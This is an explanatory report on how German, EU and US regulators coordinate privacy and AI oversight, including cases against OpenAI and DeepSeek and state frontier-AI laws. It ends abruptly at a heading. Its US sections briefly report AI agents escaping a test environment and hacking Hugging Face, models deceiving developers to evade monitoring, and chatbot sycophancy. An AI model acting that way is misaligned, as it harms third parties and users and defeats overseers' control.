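Canada's privacy commissioners each apply a different law, whereas Germany's authorities all apply the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If two German authorities disagree about a chatbot, the disagreement doesn't come from differences in the legal text, and the EU's highest court can eventually settle it. Germany therefore helps to show how much of the difficulty comes from having several regulators rather than several laws.

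German authorities still disagree about whether people can demand that their data be deleted from a large language model. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued that such a model does not store personal data, so people can demand deletion only from the data that goes into it or comes out. The German authorities' joint guidance had warned in May 2024 that filtering a chatbot's answers does not generally count as deletion, because the information may still be in the model. OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners that filtering was what it could offer for a finished model. Filtering could satisfy Hamburg's authority but probably not one that followed the joint guidance.

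### The Datenschutzkonferenz

The joint guidance came from the Datenschutzkonferenz (data protection conference), where the federal and state authorities agree on common positions. The conference has no basis in statute, and its members wrote their own rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung* (2023).

The conference has 18 members but 17 votes. The members are the federal commissioner, the 16 state commissioners and the head of a second Bavarian office, which supervises private companies. The federation and each state have one vote each, so Bavaria's two offices share a vote. The full conference meets at least twice a year, and working groups prepare its decisions.

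The members look for consensus first. If they can't reach it, a simple majority of the votes cast decides, and abstentions don't count. A resolution, which is a public statement on privacy policy, normally needs at least 12 votes and cannot pass if a member it specifically concerns votes against it. Outvoted members can have their dissent printed by name in the published document.

Under the conference's rules, a minority "should" accept the majority's decision, but nothing forces it to. An outvoted authority can keep applying its own reading to the companies in its state. This is hard for the conference to change because the GDPR requires every authority to act with complete independence, and the members can amend the voting procedure only unanimously. Parliament would probably have to make the votes binding.

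Canada's 2022 memorandum has no voting rule at all, so the German conference is a step closer to a common decision. It is also more productive on AI. Since 2024 it has published three main guides:

- **May 2024:** for organizations that choose and use AI systems, with advice such as preferring closed systems, which don't pass users' entries to the provider for its own purposes;
- **June 2025:** for developers and operators, on technical and organizational safeguards at each stage of a system's life;
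- **October 2025:** on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents before it answers.

The guides do not bind companies or courts, but companies can use them to see how the authorities holding most of the 17 votes would interpret the law. Hamburg's paper shows that one authority may still take a different position within weeks.

### How 17 votes become one

German authorities do have to agree when they deal with the rest of Europe. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives each country one vote. The federal commissioner represents Germany there, and the head of a state authority serves as deputy.

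Section 18 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act sets out how the federal and state data protection authorities reach a common position. They must inform one another early and try to agree. If they fail, the authority that leads the case proposes a position. If no authority leads, the federal commissioner and the state deputy propose one together. If those two disagree, the deputy decides the proposal on matters that belong to the states, such as schools, and the federal commissioner decides it on all others. The proposal becomes the German position unless a simple majority of the 17 votes adopts a different one. The German representatives must follow the resulting position in the negotiations.

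For example, Hamburg could argue its position on whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous to the other German authorities, but if it lost, Germany would vote against that position on the European Data Protection Board. The Board addressed this question in a December 2024 opinion requested by Ireland's authority. It concluded that authorities must assess each model individually and cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

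The procedure tends to produce a position because a proposal stands unless a majority replaces it, but states find it too complicated. A bill from the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the state governments, would replace these steps with a simple majority vote (*Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, 2026).

### One lead authority for each company

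The GDPR also provides a lead authority for companies that operate in several EU countries. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Find the main establishment.** This is normally the place of the company's central administration in the EU. If another EU office takes the decisions about personal data and can have them carried out, that office counts instead. The authority there leads.
2. **Investigate.** The lead authority shares relevant information with the "concerned" authorities, which are those in countries where the company has an office, where many people are affected or where someone has complained.
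3. **Circulate a draft decision.** The other authorities have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". Those that stay silent count as agreeing, and the decision then binds them.
4. **Revise or refer.** If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must send the dispute to the Board.
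5. **Decide.** The Board has one month to reach a two-thirds majority, which it can extend by another month. If it still has no decision, it has two more weeks to settle the matter by simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision in line with the Board's, within a month.

Canada lacks this last step. Its four offices could reach different conclusions about ChatGPT and let them all stand. European authorities that disagree about a cross-border case must reach one result, even if most of them think the lead authority got it wrong.

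A similar rule applies within Germany. A company with offices in Munich and Cologne normally answers to the authority of the state where it has its German head office, and section 18 governs any dispute about which authority that should be.

### Slow cases, and new deadlines

Most large American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of the important cases. If a woman in Leipzig complains about Instagram to Saxony's data protection authority, the authority can forward the complaint, comment on Ireland's draft decision and object to it, but it ordinarily cannot decide the case against the company.

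Critics made two main complaints about this arrangement, one of which was delay. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights organization, calculated in 2021 that 98% of 164 significant cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. That count overstates how long a typical case takes, because it came three years into the system and included recent cases. Individual cases are better evidence of delay. On May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb complained about the legal basis for advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Ireland announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

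The other complaint was that Ireland was too lenient. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, Ireland had accepted the company's argument that it needed to process the data to fulfil its contract with users. The Board rejected that argument, and the fines came to €390 million. When Ireland investigated how openly WhatsApp explained its use of data, it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. After objections from eight authorities and a binding decision by the Board, the fine was €225 million. These reversals suggest that the control on the lead authority works, though it adds time. WhatsApp's case took nearly three years, including about nine months after Ireland circulated its draft.

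A concerned authority can act alone in an emergency, but only on its own territory and for up to three months. Hamburg used this power in May 2021, when it banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. It then asked the Board for lasting measures across the EU, but the Board declined in July because it did not consider the urgency proven.

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 on the procedure for cross-border cases. It will apply from April 2, 2027. The lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision and may take up to 12 more in complex cases. A simplified procedure for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints are admissible and on the right of both sides to be heard. The lead authority must send the others a summary of the key issues early, so that they can raise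 disagreements before it finishes its draft.

The deadlines address the worst delays, but a complex case could still take 27 months to reach a draft and, if the authorities then went through every stage of a dispute, about 32 months to reach a decision. The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT took 36 months.

### OpenAI: the same questions from several states

The lead-authority system did not apply to OpenAI when ChatGPT came out, because the company had no establishment in the EU. Every national authority and every German state authority could therefore act against it.

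Italy's authority acted first, ordering OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. The German authorities coordinated their response through an AI task force of the Datenschutzkonferenz. In April several of them, including those of Hesse, Rhineland-Palatinate and Schleswig-Holstein, sent OpenAI largely the same questions. They asked where the training data had come from, what legal basis OpenAI had for using it, how the company protected children and how people could exercise their rights. The answers led to a second round of questions that autumn.

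At European level, the Board set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023 so that national authorities could exchange information, and it published preliminary views in May 2024. OpenAI had by then made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, starting on February 15, 2024. Ireland became the lead authority for the company's conduct from that date, while national authorities kept the power to deal with earlier conduct. Italy used that power in December 2024 to impose a €15 million fine, which OpenAI contested, and sent the file to Ireland to deal with any continuing conduct.

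No German authority seems to have published a formal decision on OpenAI's conduct before February 2024. Having one law did not by itself give the German authorities a reason to finish. They spared the company sixteen different questionnaires, as a Canadian joint investigation would, but they did not share a team, a laboratory or a final report. Canada's joint investigation began a month after the first German letters and was slow, but it produced an account of the facts that the public can read.

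### DeepSeek: reaching a company through the app stores

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. It has no branch in the EU, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores*, but the GDPR applies because it offers its app in German to users in Germany. It also has no lead authority, so once again each state could act.

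Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, took the case. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, and the GDPR allows a company to send data to a country without recognized protection only if it provides suitable safeguards. According to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*, Kamp found that DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that the data was as well protected in China as in the EU. She cited Chinese authorities' extensive access to companies' data and users' lack of enforceable rights.

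On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to meet the legal requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Regulators usually fine companies for GDPR breaches, but a fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no European office. On June 27, the commissioner instead notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that the app was illegal content (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). The data protection commissioners of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen took part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google*.

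An Article 16 notice suited a state authority because anyone may send one, whereas the authority can issue orders only within its own state. Four authorities could therefore request a nationwide block without the other twelve. Apple and Google had to review the notice and decide for themselves whether to act on it, and it is unclear what they decided.

Theodore Christakis, a law professor, criticized the method in an article summarized by the Cross-Border Data Forum. He considers the claim of an illegal transfer legally weak and fears that app stores could end up judging complicated privacy disputes. He also warns that non-binding notices could lead to an app being treated as illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. His objection about the transfer is serious because the Board's guidelines define a "transfer" as one organization sending data to another abroad, and people who type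 into DeepSeek's app give their data to the Chinese company directly. Berlin could probably have avoided this problem by relying on other GDPR duties, such as security or transparency. A lead authority would reduce the risk of different outcomes across countries, but the GDPR provides none for a company that has no establishment in the EU.

### Who supervises AI systems under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products, with stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. Each EU country had to name its supervisory authorities by August 2, 2025, according to the German government's bill, published by the Bundestag. Germany missed that deadline by almost a year. Its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, on July 28, 2026.

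The default authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, energy networks and the post. The law makes several exceptions.

| AI system | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Most AI systems | Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product, often a state office |
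| AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity, such as a bank's credit scoring | BaFin, the federal financial regulator, in most cases |
| High-risk AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI that state and local public bodies use | An authority chosen by each state |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority chosen by each state |

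The exception for state bodies takes priority, which limits the chamber's role. Most German police officers work for the states, so each state decides who supervises its police force's AI. The table does not include general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which the European Commission supervises.

If an employer in Munich uses AI to rank job applicants, the Bundesnetzagentur checks whether the system meets the AI Act, and Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector checks whether the employer may use the applicants' data this way. The Bundesnetzagentur must involve the data protection authority when a case affects data protection, and the two must tell each other about planned measures. They may also exchange personal data and trade secrets and use them in their own cases, but only as far as strictly necessary. The German law permits this sharing directly,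 whereas Canada's commissioners need a written agreement before they can share files.

The law provides no way to settle a dispute between the two offices. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is supposed to work towards uniform answers to general legal questions, and it may set up a committee of federal and state authorities. It cannot give orders to the data protection authorities, which EU law would prohibit. The employer could therefore pass one inspection and fail the other because the two laws set different tests. OpenAI had a similarly split result in Canada, but for a different reason.

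### What the data protection authorities wanted

The data protection authorities had wanted a much larger role. In May 2024 their joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz, proposed that they supervise AI systems generally, because they already had the experience and offices in every state. The government preferred a single federal agency, which industry also supported. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the technology industry association Bitkom welcomed the certainty about who is responsible for what.

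The stronger objection concerned the police, borders and courts. Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires a country to assign the supervision of high-risk AI in these fields to its data protection authorities or to another authority that meets the same conditions, including independence. State commissioners argued that this supervision belonged to them and that moving it would weaken the protection of fundamental rights. The federal commissioner also addressed how AI supervision relates to data protection in a statement to parliament (BfDI (2026)).

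The final law formally addresses the objection about independence. The chamber takes no instructions and must report to parliament every year, and staff answer only to its members while working for it. But its three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents, who otherwise run an agency under the federal government. This dual role makes it hard for them to be independent of the government. The chamber's first annual report, due by March 31, 2027, may offer some evidence of how it manages this.

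State governments did not always want more responsibility. In March 2026 the Bundesrat asked that the Bundesnetzagentur also supervise AI in regulated products, in place of the existing product authorities, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The final law kept the product authorities. The Bundesrat still approved it in July, after an attempt to send it to mediation failed, according to Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026).

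### Should one federal office supervise all companies' use of data?

While Germany was deciding who should supervise AI, it also reconsidered who should supervise privacy in business. Companies had complained about the existing system for years. Bitkom (2025) describes many differing interpretations, uneven enforcement and long coordination between authorities, which make decisions hard to plan for.

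In June 2026 the state data protection authorities unanimously adopted a reform paper, *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2026), which rejects as myths the claims that supervision lacks uniformity and that centralizing it would be more efficient. They proposed giving the Datenschutzkonferenz a basis in law and the power to make binding decisions by majority vote.

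The Bundesrat's bill, which the state governments adopted on July 10, follows the same idea. It has three main parts:

- **Binding votes.** Majority decisions of the conference would bind its members, though companies and individuals could not rely on them in court.
- **One authority for a corporate group.** Related companies that process data in several states could ask to deal with a single authority, normally the one where the member with the highest German turnover is based.
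- **One check for all.** Once an authority had assessed a system, its assessment would bind the others wherever someone else used the system without major changes.

The third part would matter most for AI, because many organizations buy the same product. If Hamburg accepted a chatbot for one insurer, Bavaria would have to accept it for another. That saves work, but it gives great influence to the first authority that reviews a product, and vendors would have good reason to seek out a lenient one. The second part has a smaller loophole of the same kind, because the authority that companies apply to becomes responsible if the proper one doesn't confirm its role within a month.

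In its reply, the federal government objected that the bill's binding votes might infringe the independence that EU law guarantees to each authority. It said they might also breach the German constitution's ban on mixed administration, which requires federal and state authorities to keep their responsibilities separate.

The federal government proposed centralizing data protection supervision. On December 2, 2026, the cabinet adopted a two-page outline under which the federal commissioner would take over supervision of business "as completely as possible" (Dachwitz, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*). The states would continue to supervise their own public bodies and non-commercial organizations such as clubs. The federal parliament would elect the president of the federal commissioner's office, and the Bundesrat would elect the vice-president. The Datenschutzkonferenz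 would get a legal basis and a permanent office hosted by the federal commissioner.

The line between commercial and non-commercial activity is already unclear, since a sports club that runs a restaurant might fall on either side. Staffing is also a problem, because a central office with too few people would rarely enforce the law, even if it did so uniformly. The state authorities once estimated that the federal office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, while the federal commissioner at the time put the need between the high tens and the low hundreds. The government gave no number and made the whole plan subject to funding.

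The state authorities said the plan was legally untenable and costly, and would create uncertainty during the transition. They backed the Bundesrat's bill instead in a press release, *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2026). The government believes it does not need the Bundesrat's consent, because it relies on federal powers over economic and labour law. The states may well challenge this in court.

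In early December 2026, none of this had changed the law. *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the federal and state governments agreed in 2025 to complete the reform by the end of 2027, and that a spokesperson for the federal commissioner considered a transfer of tasks feasible from 2028. Until the law changes, a company answers to the authority in its own state.

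For AI, centralization would help most where the GDPR provides no lead authority. One federal office could have acted against DeepSeek nationwide, without needing other states to join. A German insurer with branches in ten states would get one interpretation of the law, although it would still answer to BaFin for the same system under the AI Act. The plan would change little for OpenAI, because Ireland would still lead its case and Germany would still have one vote.

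## How do US states coordinate with one another on privacy and AI?

An online shop that sells data about its customers in Denver, Hartford and Los Angeles must obey three state privacy laws and answer to four regulators, because California has two. Each state writes and interprets its own law, whereas Germany's authorities share one. The states cooperate voluntarily, mostly through their attorneys general, who are now also acting against AI companies.

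### The Consortium of Privacy Regulators

In April 2025, eight regulators formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators to coordinate enforcement of their privacy laws. The founders were the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon. In California, the agency and the attorney general both enforce the state's privacy law.

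The Consortium depends on its members having similar laws. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *State Regulators Form Bipartisan Consortium to Collaborate on Privacy Issues*, these laws all let people see their data, delete it, and stop businesses from selling it. Canada's substantially similar laws work on the same principle, but the federal cabinet decides whether a provincial law is similar enough, while the Consortium's regulators decided for themselves.

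The founders signed a memorandum of understanding. According to Ridgway, Slawe and Zivkovic, in *Eight-State Consortium of Privacy Regulators Marks Shift Toward Coordinated Enforcement*, its main terms are regular meetings, shared enforcement priorities, coordinated investigations, and pooled technical and legal expertise. Neither their summary nor the founding announcement describes a lead authority, a vote or a joint report. Canada's 2022 memorandum at least sets a minimum number of meetings and a process for settling disagreements.

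The Consortium seems to have changed regulators' habits less than its launch suggested. Michael Macko, the California agency's head of enforcement, told IAPP that it formalizes existing contacts and that any state regulator may join. Michele Lucan, a senior lawyer in the Connecticut attorney general's office, said companies benefit from dealing with a group of regulators instead of answering each one separately. Canadian regulators make the same argument, but neither they nor Lucan give figures to support it.

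Minnesota and New Hampshire joined a privacy enforcement coalition in October 2025, the year their privacy laws took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota, New Hampshire Join Privacy Enforcement Coalition*, 2025). The coalition then had ten regulators from nine states. Twenty states have comprehensive privacy laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, so fewer than half of them had joined.

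Texas, the most populous state after California, was not a member at that point. It has a comprehensive privacy law and has won large cases alone. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced privacy settlements of $1.4 billion with Meta in 2024 and $1.375 billion with Google in 2025, so his office has less to gain from pooling lawyers than New Hampshire's does. But a company that settled with every Consortium member could still face a case from Texas.

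### A joint sweep on opt-out signals

The Consortium's members have cooperated most visibly on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends a signal telling each website a person visits not to sell or share their data. The laws of California, Colorado and Connecticut require businesses to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. In September 2025 the California agency and the three states' attorneys general announced that they were writing to businesses that appeared to ignore it.

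This was a good subject for a first joint effort because the duty is nearly the same in all three states and an investigator can check compliance without the company's help, by visiting a website with the signal on and watching whether data still goes to advertisers. Stevie DeGroff, a lawyer in Colorado's attorney general's office, had told IAPP in April to expect firmer enforcement where state laws line up.

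The regulators did not publish joint findings from the sweep, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the businesses changed their practices or whether the three states agreed on what counted as a violation.

Similar cooperation on AI would probably start with automated decisions. NAAG notes that most of the twenty state privacy laws let people opt out of high-risk automated decision-making and require businesses to assess its risks. If an insurer used one scoring program in several member states, the regulators could compare its risk assessments. They would have much more trouble with a question like whether OpenAI could train on old forum posts, which the Canadian offices faced, because most of the evidence is inside the company and the state laws are less consistent on the issue.

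### How a multistate investigation works

Attorneys general were investigating companies together long before the Consortium existed. They don't need a privacy or AI statute to do it, because every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A multistate investigation usually follows these steps:

1. A few offices begin an inquiry and invite others to join. The ones that do most of the work are the lead states.
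2. A lead state sends the company a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents, under its own state's law. The company often agrees to let the other states see its answers, since each of them could otherwise send a subpoena of its own.
3. The states sign a common-interest agreement. It commits them to confidentiality and helps their lawyers exchange legal analysis without giving up the right to withhold it from the company.
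4. The lead states negotiate for the group. If they reach a deal, each state typically files its own complaint and settlement in its own courts, with largely the same terms. If they don't, the states can sue together or separately.

A lead state has much less power than a lead authority under European law. It can't make a decision that binds the other states, and any of them can leave and pursue the company alone.

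Google's location-tracking settlements show why a state might want to act alone. In November 2022, 40 attorneys general led by Oregon and Nebraska announced a $391.5 million settlement over claims that Google had misled people about when it recorded their location, an average of just under $10 million per state. Arizona, which had sued on its own in 2020, had settled a month earlier for $85 million. California also acted separately, settling for $93 million in 2023.

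New Mexico's award against Meta, larger than the sum 48 states accepted together, fits the same pattern. These figures don't prove that going alone wins a state more money, since a state is more likely to do so when it has strong evidence and enough lawyers. But they suggest that coalitions have trouble keeping their strongest potential members. Small states in the Google coalition, however, shared in a settlement they could hardly have won with their own staff.

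### The coalition subpoena to OpenAI

On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. Méndez and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, reported that it asked for documents on:

- advertising, and how the company keeps users engaged and coming back;
- its handling of consumer and health data;
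- minors and seniors;
- its deep learning models and internal policies.

*OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list, which also includes "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation into OpenAI, according to a New York Times report summarized in the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. The number of states involved is less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) gives 42, while Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) mentions only "several states". The larger figure could come from a December 2025 letter that 42 attorneys general sent to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional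 answers. That letter called for safety testing, clear warnings and procedures to recall dangerous systems, according to the Hartford Business Journal.

The subpoena could be a follow-up to that letter. Both concern sycophancy, and a subpoena is the obvious next step if a company's voluntary answers don't satisfy the states. But the coalition has not explained its reasons. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general. The company had filed confidentially to go public a few days before, which may have strengthened the states' position because investors dislike open-ended legal risk.

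The coalition does not appear to have announced any findings, complaint or settlement by early December 2026. Other states acted separately. Florida sued OpenAI at the start of June, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. Around the start of October, California disclosed its own subpoena about the hacking risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. It sued the company in November.

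### Compared with a Canadian joint report

The public learns much less from a multistate investigation than from a Canadian one, at least while it is under way. The four Canadian offices announced in 2023 what they were examining and later published a detailed account of how OpenAI had trained its models. News of the American investigation came from unnamed sources and from OpenAI. Condon reported that the Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and none replied before the story ran.

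If the case ends in a settlement, the public may still learn little about how the law applies. Companies usually settle without admitting that they broke the law, and the documents list what the company must do with little legal reasoning. A small developer that wanted to know whether it could train on public forums would find several pages on the question in the Canadian report, but might find only OpenAI's promises in a settlement with OpenAI.

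American settlements are stronger once reached. Each state normally asks a judge to approve its settlement as a court order, so it can return to the same court if the company breaks its promises. Canada's federal commissioner would first have to sue and prove the case. Settlements also usually require the company to pay money, which the ChatGPT report did not.

A subpoena should also get more information out of a reluctant company than a request for cooperation, but it can take a long time. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI may contest this account.

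### Three state laws on frontier AI

General consumer law covers what companies tell their customers and how they treat them. It is less suited to a model's dangerous capabilities when the company has misled no one about them, so frontier AI laws address those. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) cites it as an example of states acting where Congress has not. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

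| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed it | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
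| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A developer that departs from its own published framework breaks California's law, but the law does not set the level of risk a developer may accept.

California and New York differ most on incident reporting. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York allows 72 hours for all critical safety incidents, and *Connecticut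 and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) describes this as a duty to report to the state. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

The attorney general enforces the law in both states. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while Quebec's privacy regulator can penalize a company up to 2%. The laws probably depend more on publicity and developers' wish to avoid a public dispute with a state than on the size of the fines.

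#### How the states copied one another

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California's law existed. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite dropped the ban and the larger penalties but kept the 72-hour deadline.

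Illinois kept the general approach and added mandatory audits. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require them. Without audits, a state has to rely heavily on a developer's own account of whether it follows its framework. If the Illinois audit results become public, they could also help California, since the largest developers are likely to use the same framework in every state.

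Because the states built on one another's laws, developers can plan for the strictest version of each duty and treat the three laws almost as one. This coordination requires no formal agreement, but it works only while legislatures choose to copy one another. A fourth state could write a quite different law, and New York's governor, who brought that state's law closer to California's, would have no say over it.

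#### Can one filing satisfy two states?

A single safety framework can probably satisfy both California and New York, since the developer publishes it and the two laws ask for similar contents. Incidents, however, must be reported to each state separately, and the deadlines differ. If a developer discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027 that one of its models has caused a critical safety incident, and both deadlines run from that day, its report is due to New York on Thursday, March 4 and to California on March 16. The company could send the same report to both offices on March 4, but each state could still decide separately whether it was late or incomplete.

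Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting requirement that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated requirement then meets the state requirement. This resembles Canada's approach to substantially similar laws, except that here the state decides whether to defer to the federal government. The provision does not cover other states' laws, so a report to New York cannot replace one to California.

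The law also lets California's officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". It is unclear whether the last phrase includes agencies in other states. If it doesn't, officials in California and New York could each hold a report on the same incident but not be free to compare them. Canadian privacy commissioners solved this problem with express powers to share files, and adding a similar clause to the three frontier laws would be a fairly small amendment.

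### The September 2026 letter to Congress

Despite these laws, many attorneys general do not think the states can manage frontier AI alone. In a letter dated September 23, 2026, a coalition led by New York's Letitia James asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to regulate the industry immediately. The letter followed reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attorneys general were already trying to hold developers accountable under state law, but they wrote that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters."

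Twenty-six attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, signed the appeal for Congress to regulate AI. The headline of ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) is one state short, but the article lists New York and 23 others.

The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) sets out what the coalition said any federal law must include:

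- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks;
- government-led responses to AI incidents, with public findings;
- experienced safety leaders who can make decisions free of pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- a ban on preempting state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal protections.

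Connecticut Daily Intel also reports a request for safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour. The demand for public findings is notable because the states' own investigation of OpenAI has produced none so far. If a federal incident investigator published its results, the states would have something like the factual part of a Canadian joint report, and each could act on it under its own law.

The last demand in the list combines keeping state laws with co-enforcement, in which federal and state officials both enforce a single federal rule. State officials could have either without the other, and at least one signatory had been willing to accept co-enforcement alone. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had written in an earlier letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, that federal law could appropriately displace state regulation if it was robust and state attorneys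 general could enforce it. Colorado nonetheless signed the September letter, which rules out preemption altogether. Weiser may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents, or he may have accepted stronger wording than his own so that the coalition could speak together.

Most of the letter's signatories came from one party. Of the nine states known to be in the Consortium, all but Indiana and New Hampshire signed it. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had sent OpenAI a separate letter in early August, demanding that it preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. Only Oklahoma signed both letters, according to Connecticut Daily Intel. About 40 attorneys general therefore signed at least one of the letters within two months, but in two separate groups, one writing to OpenAI and the other to Congress.

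## Will US federal law displace state AI laws, and should it?

Congress has not passed a law that displaces state AI laws, and the president cannot do so alone. In early December 2026, California's frontier AI law was in force, and New York's and Illinois's were weeks from taking effect. The bills that would override all three were still pending in Congress.

### What can displace a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can displace state law expressly, as it did for air fares. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law must give way, for example because a company could not obey both laws. That argument rarely helps an AI developer today, because there is no federal statute on frontier AI for a state law to conflict with.

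A federal agency's rule can also displace state law, but only on a subject that Congress has given the agency power to regulate. The Federal Communications Commission can do this for some telephone and broadband matters. Its power to decide what an AI developer must disclose about a model's safety is much more doubtful.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court or ask an agency to consider a rule, but it cannot cancel the state law. The state can keep enforcing its law until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

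Congress cannot simply order state legislatures not to legislate. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because it gave orders to states rather than regulating private businesses. A preemption clause is legally safer in a statute that puts duties on companies and protects them from additional state duties. A detailed federal AI law would therefore be safer than a bare ban on state AI laws.

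### From a 99–1 vote to a White House framework

Congress first tried to block state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year halt on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate tied its version to federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Late in the year, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out.

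On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some broadband funding. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026.

The order also called for a legislative proposal to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. Under the proposal, states could still protect children and decide how their own agencies use AI, but could not regulate model development. The proposal had no legal force, so the task force's lawsuits were the only direct threat to state laws.

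### The Colorado case

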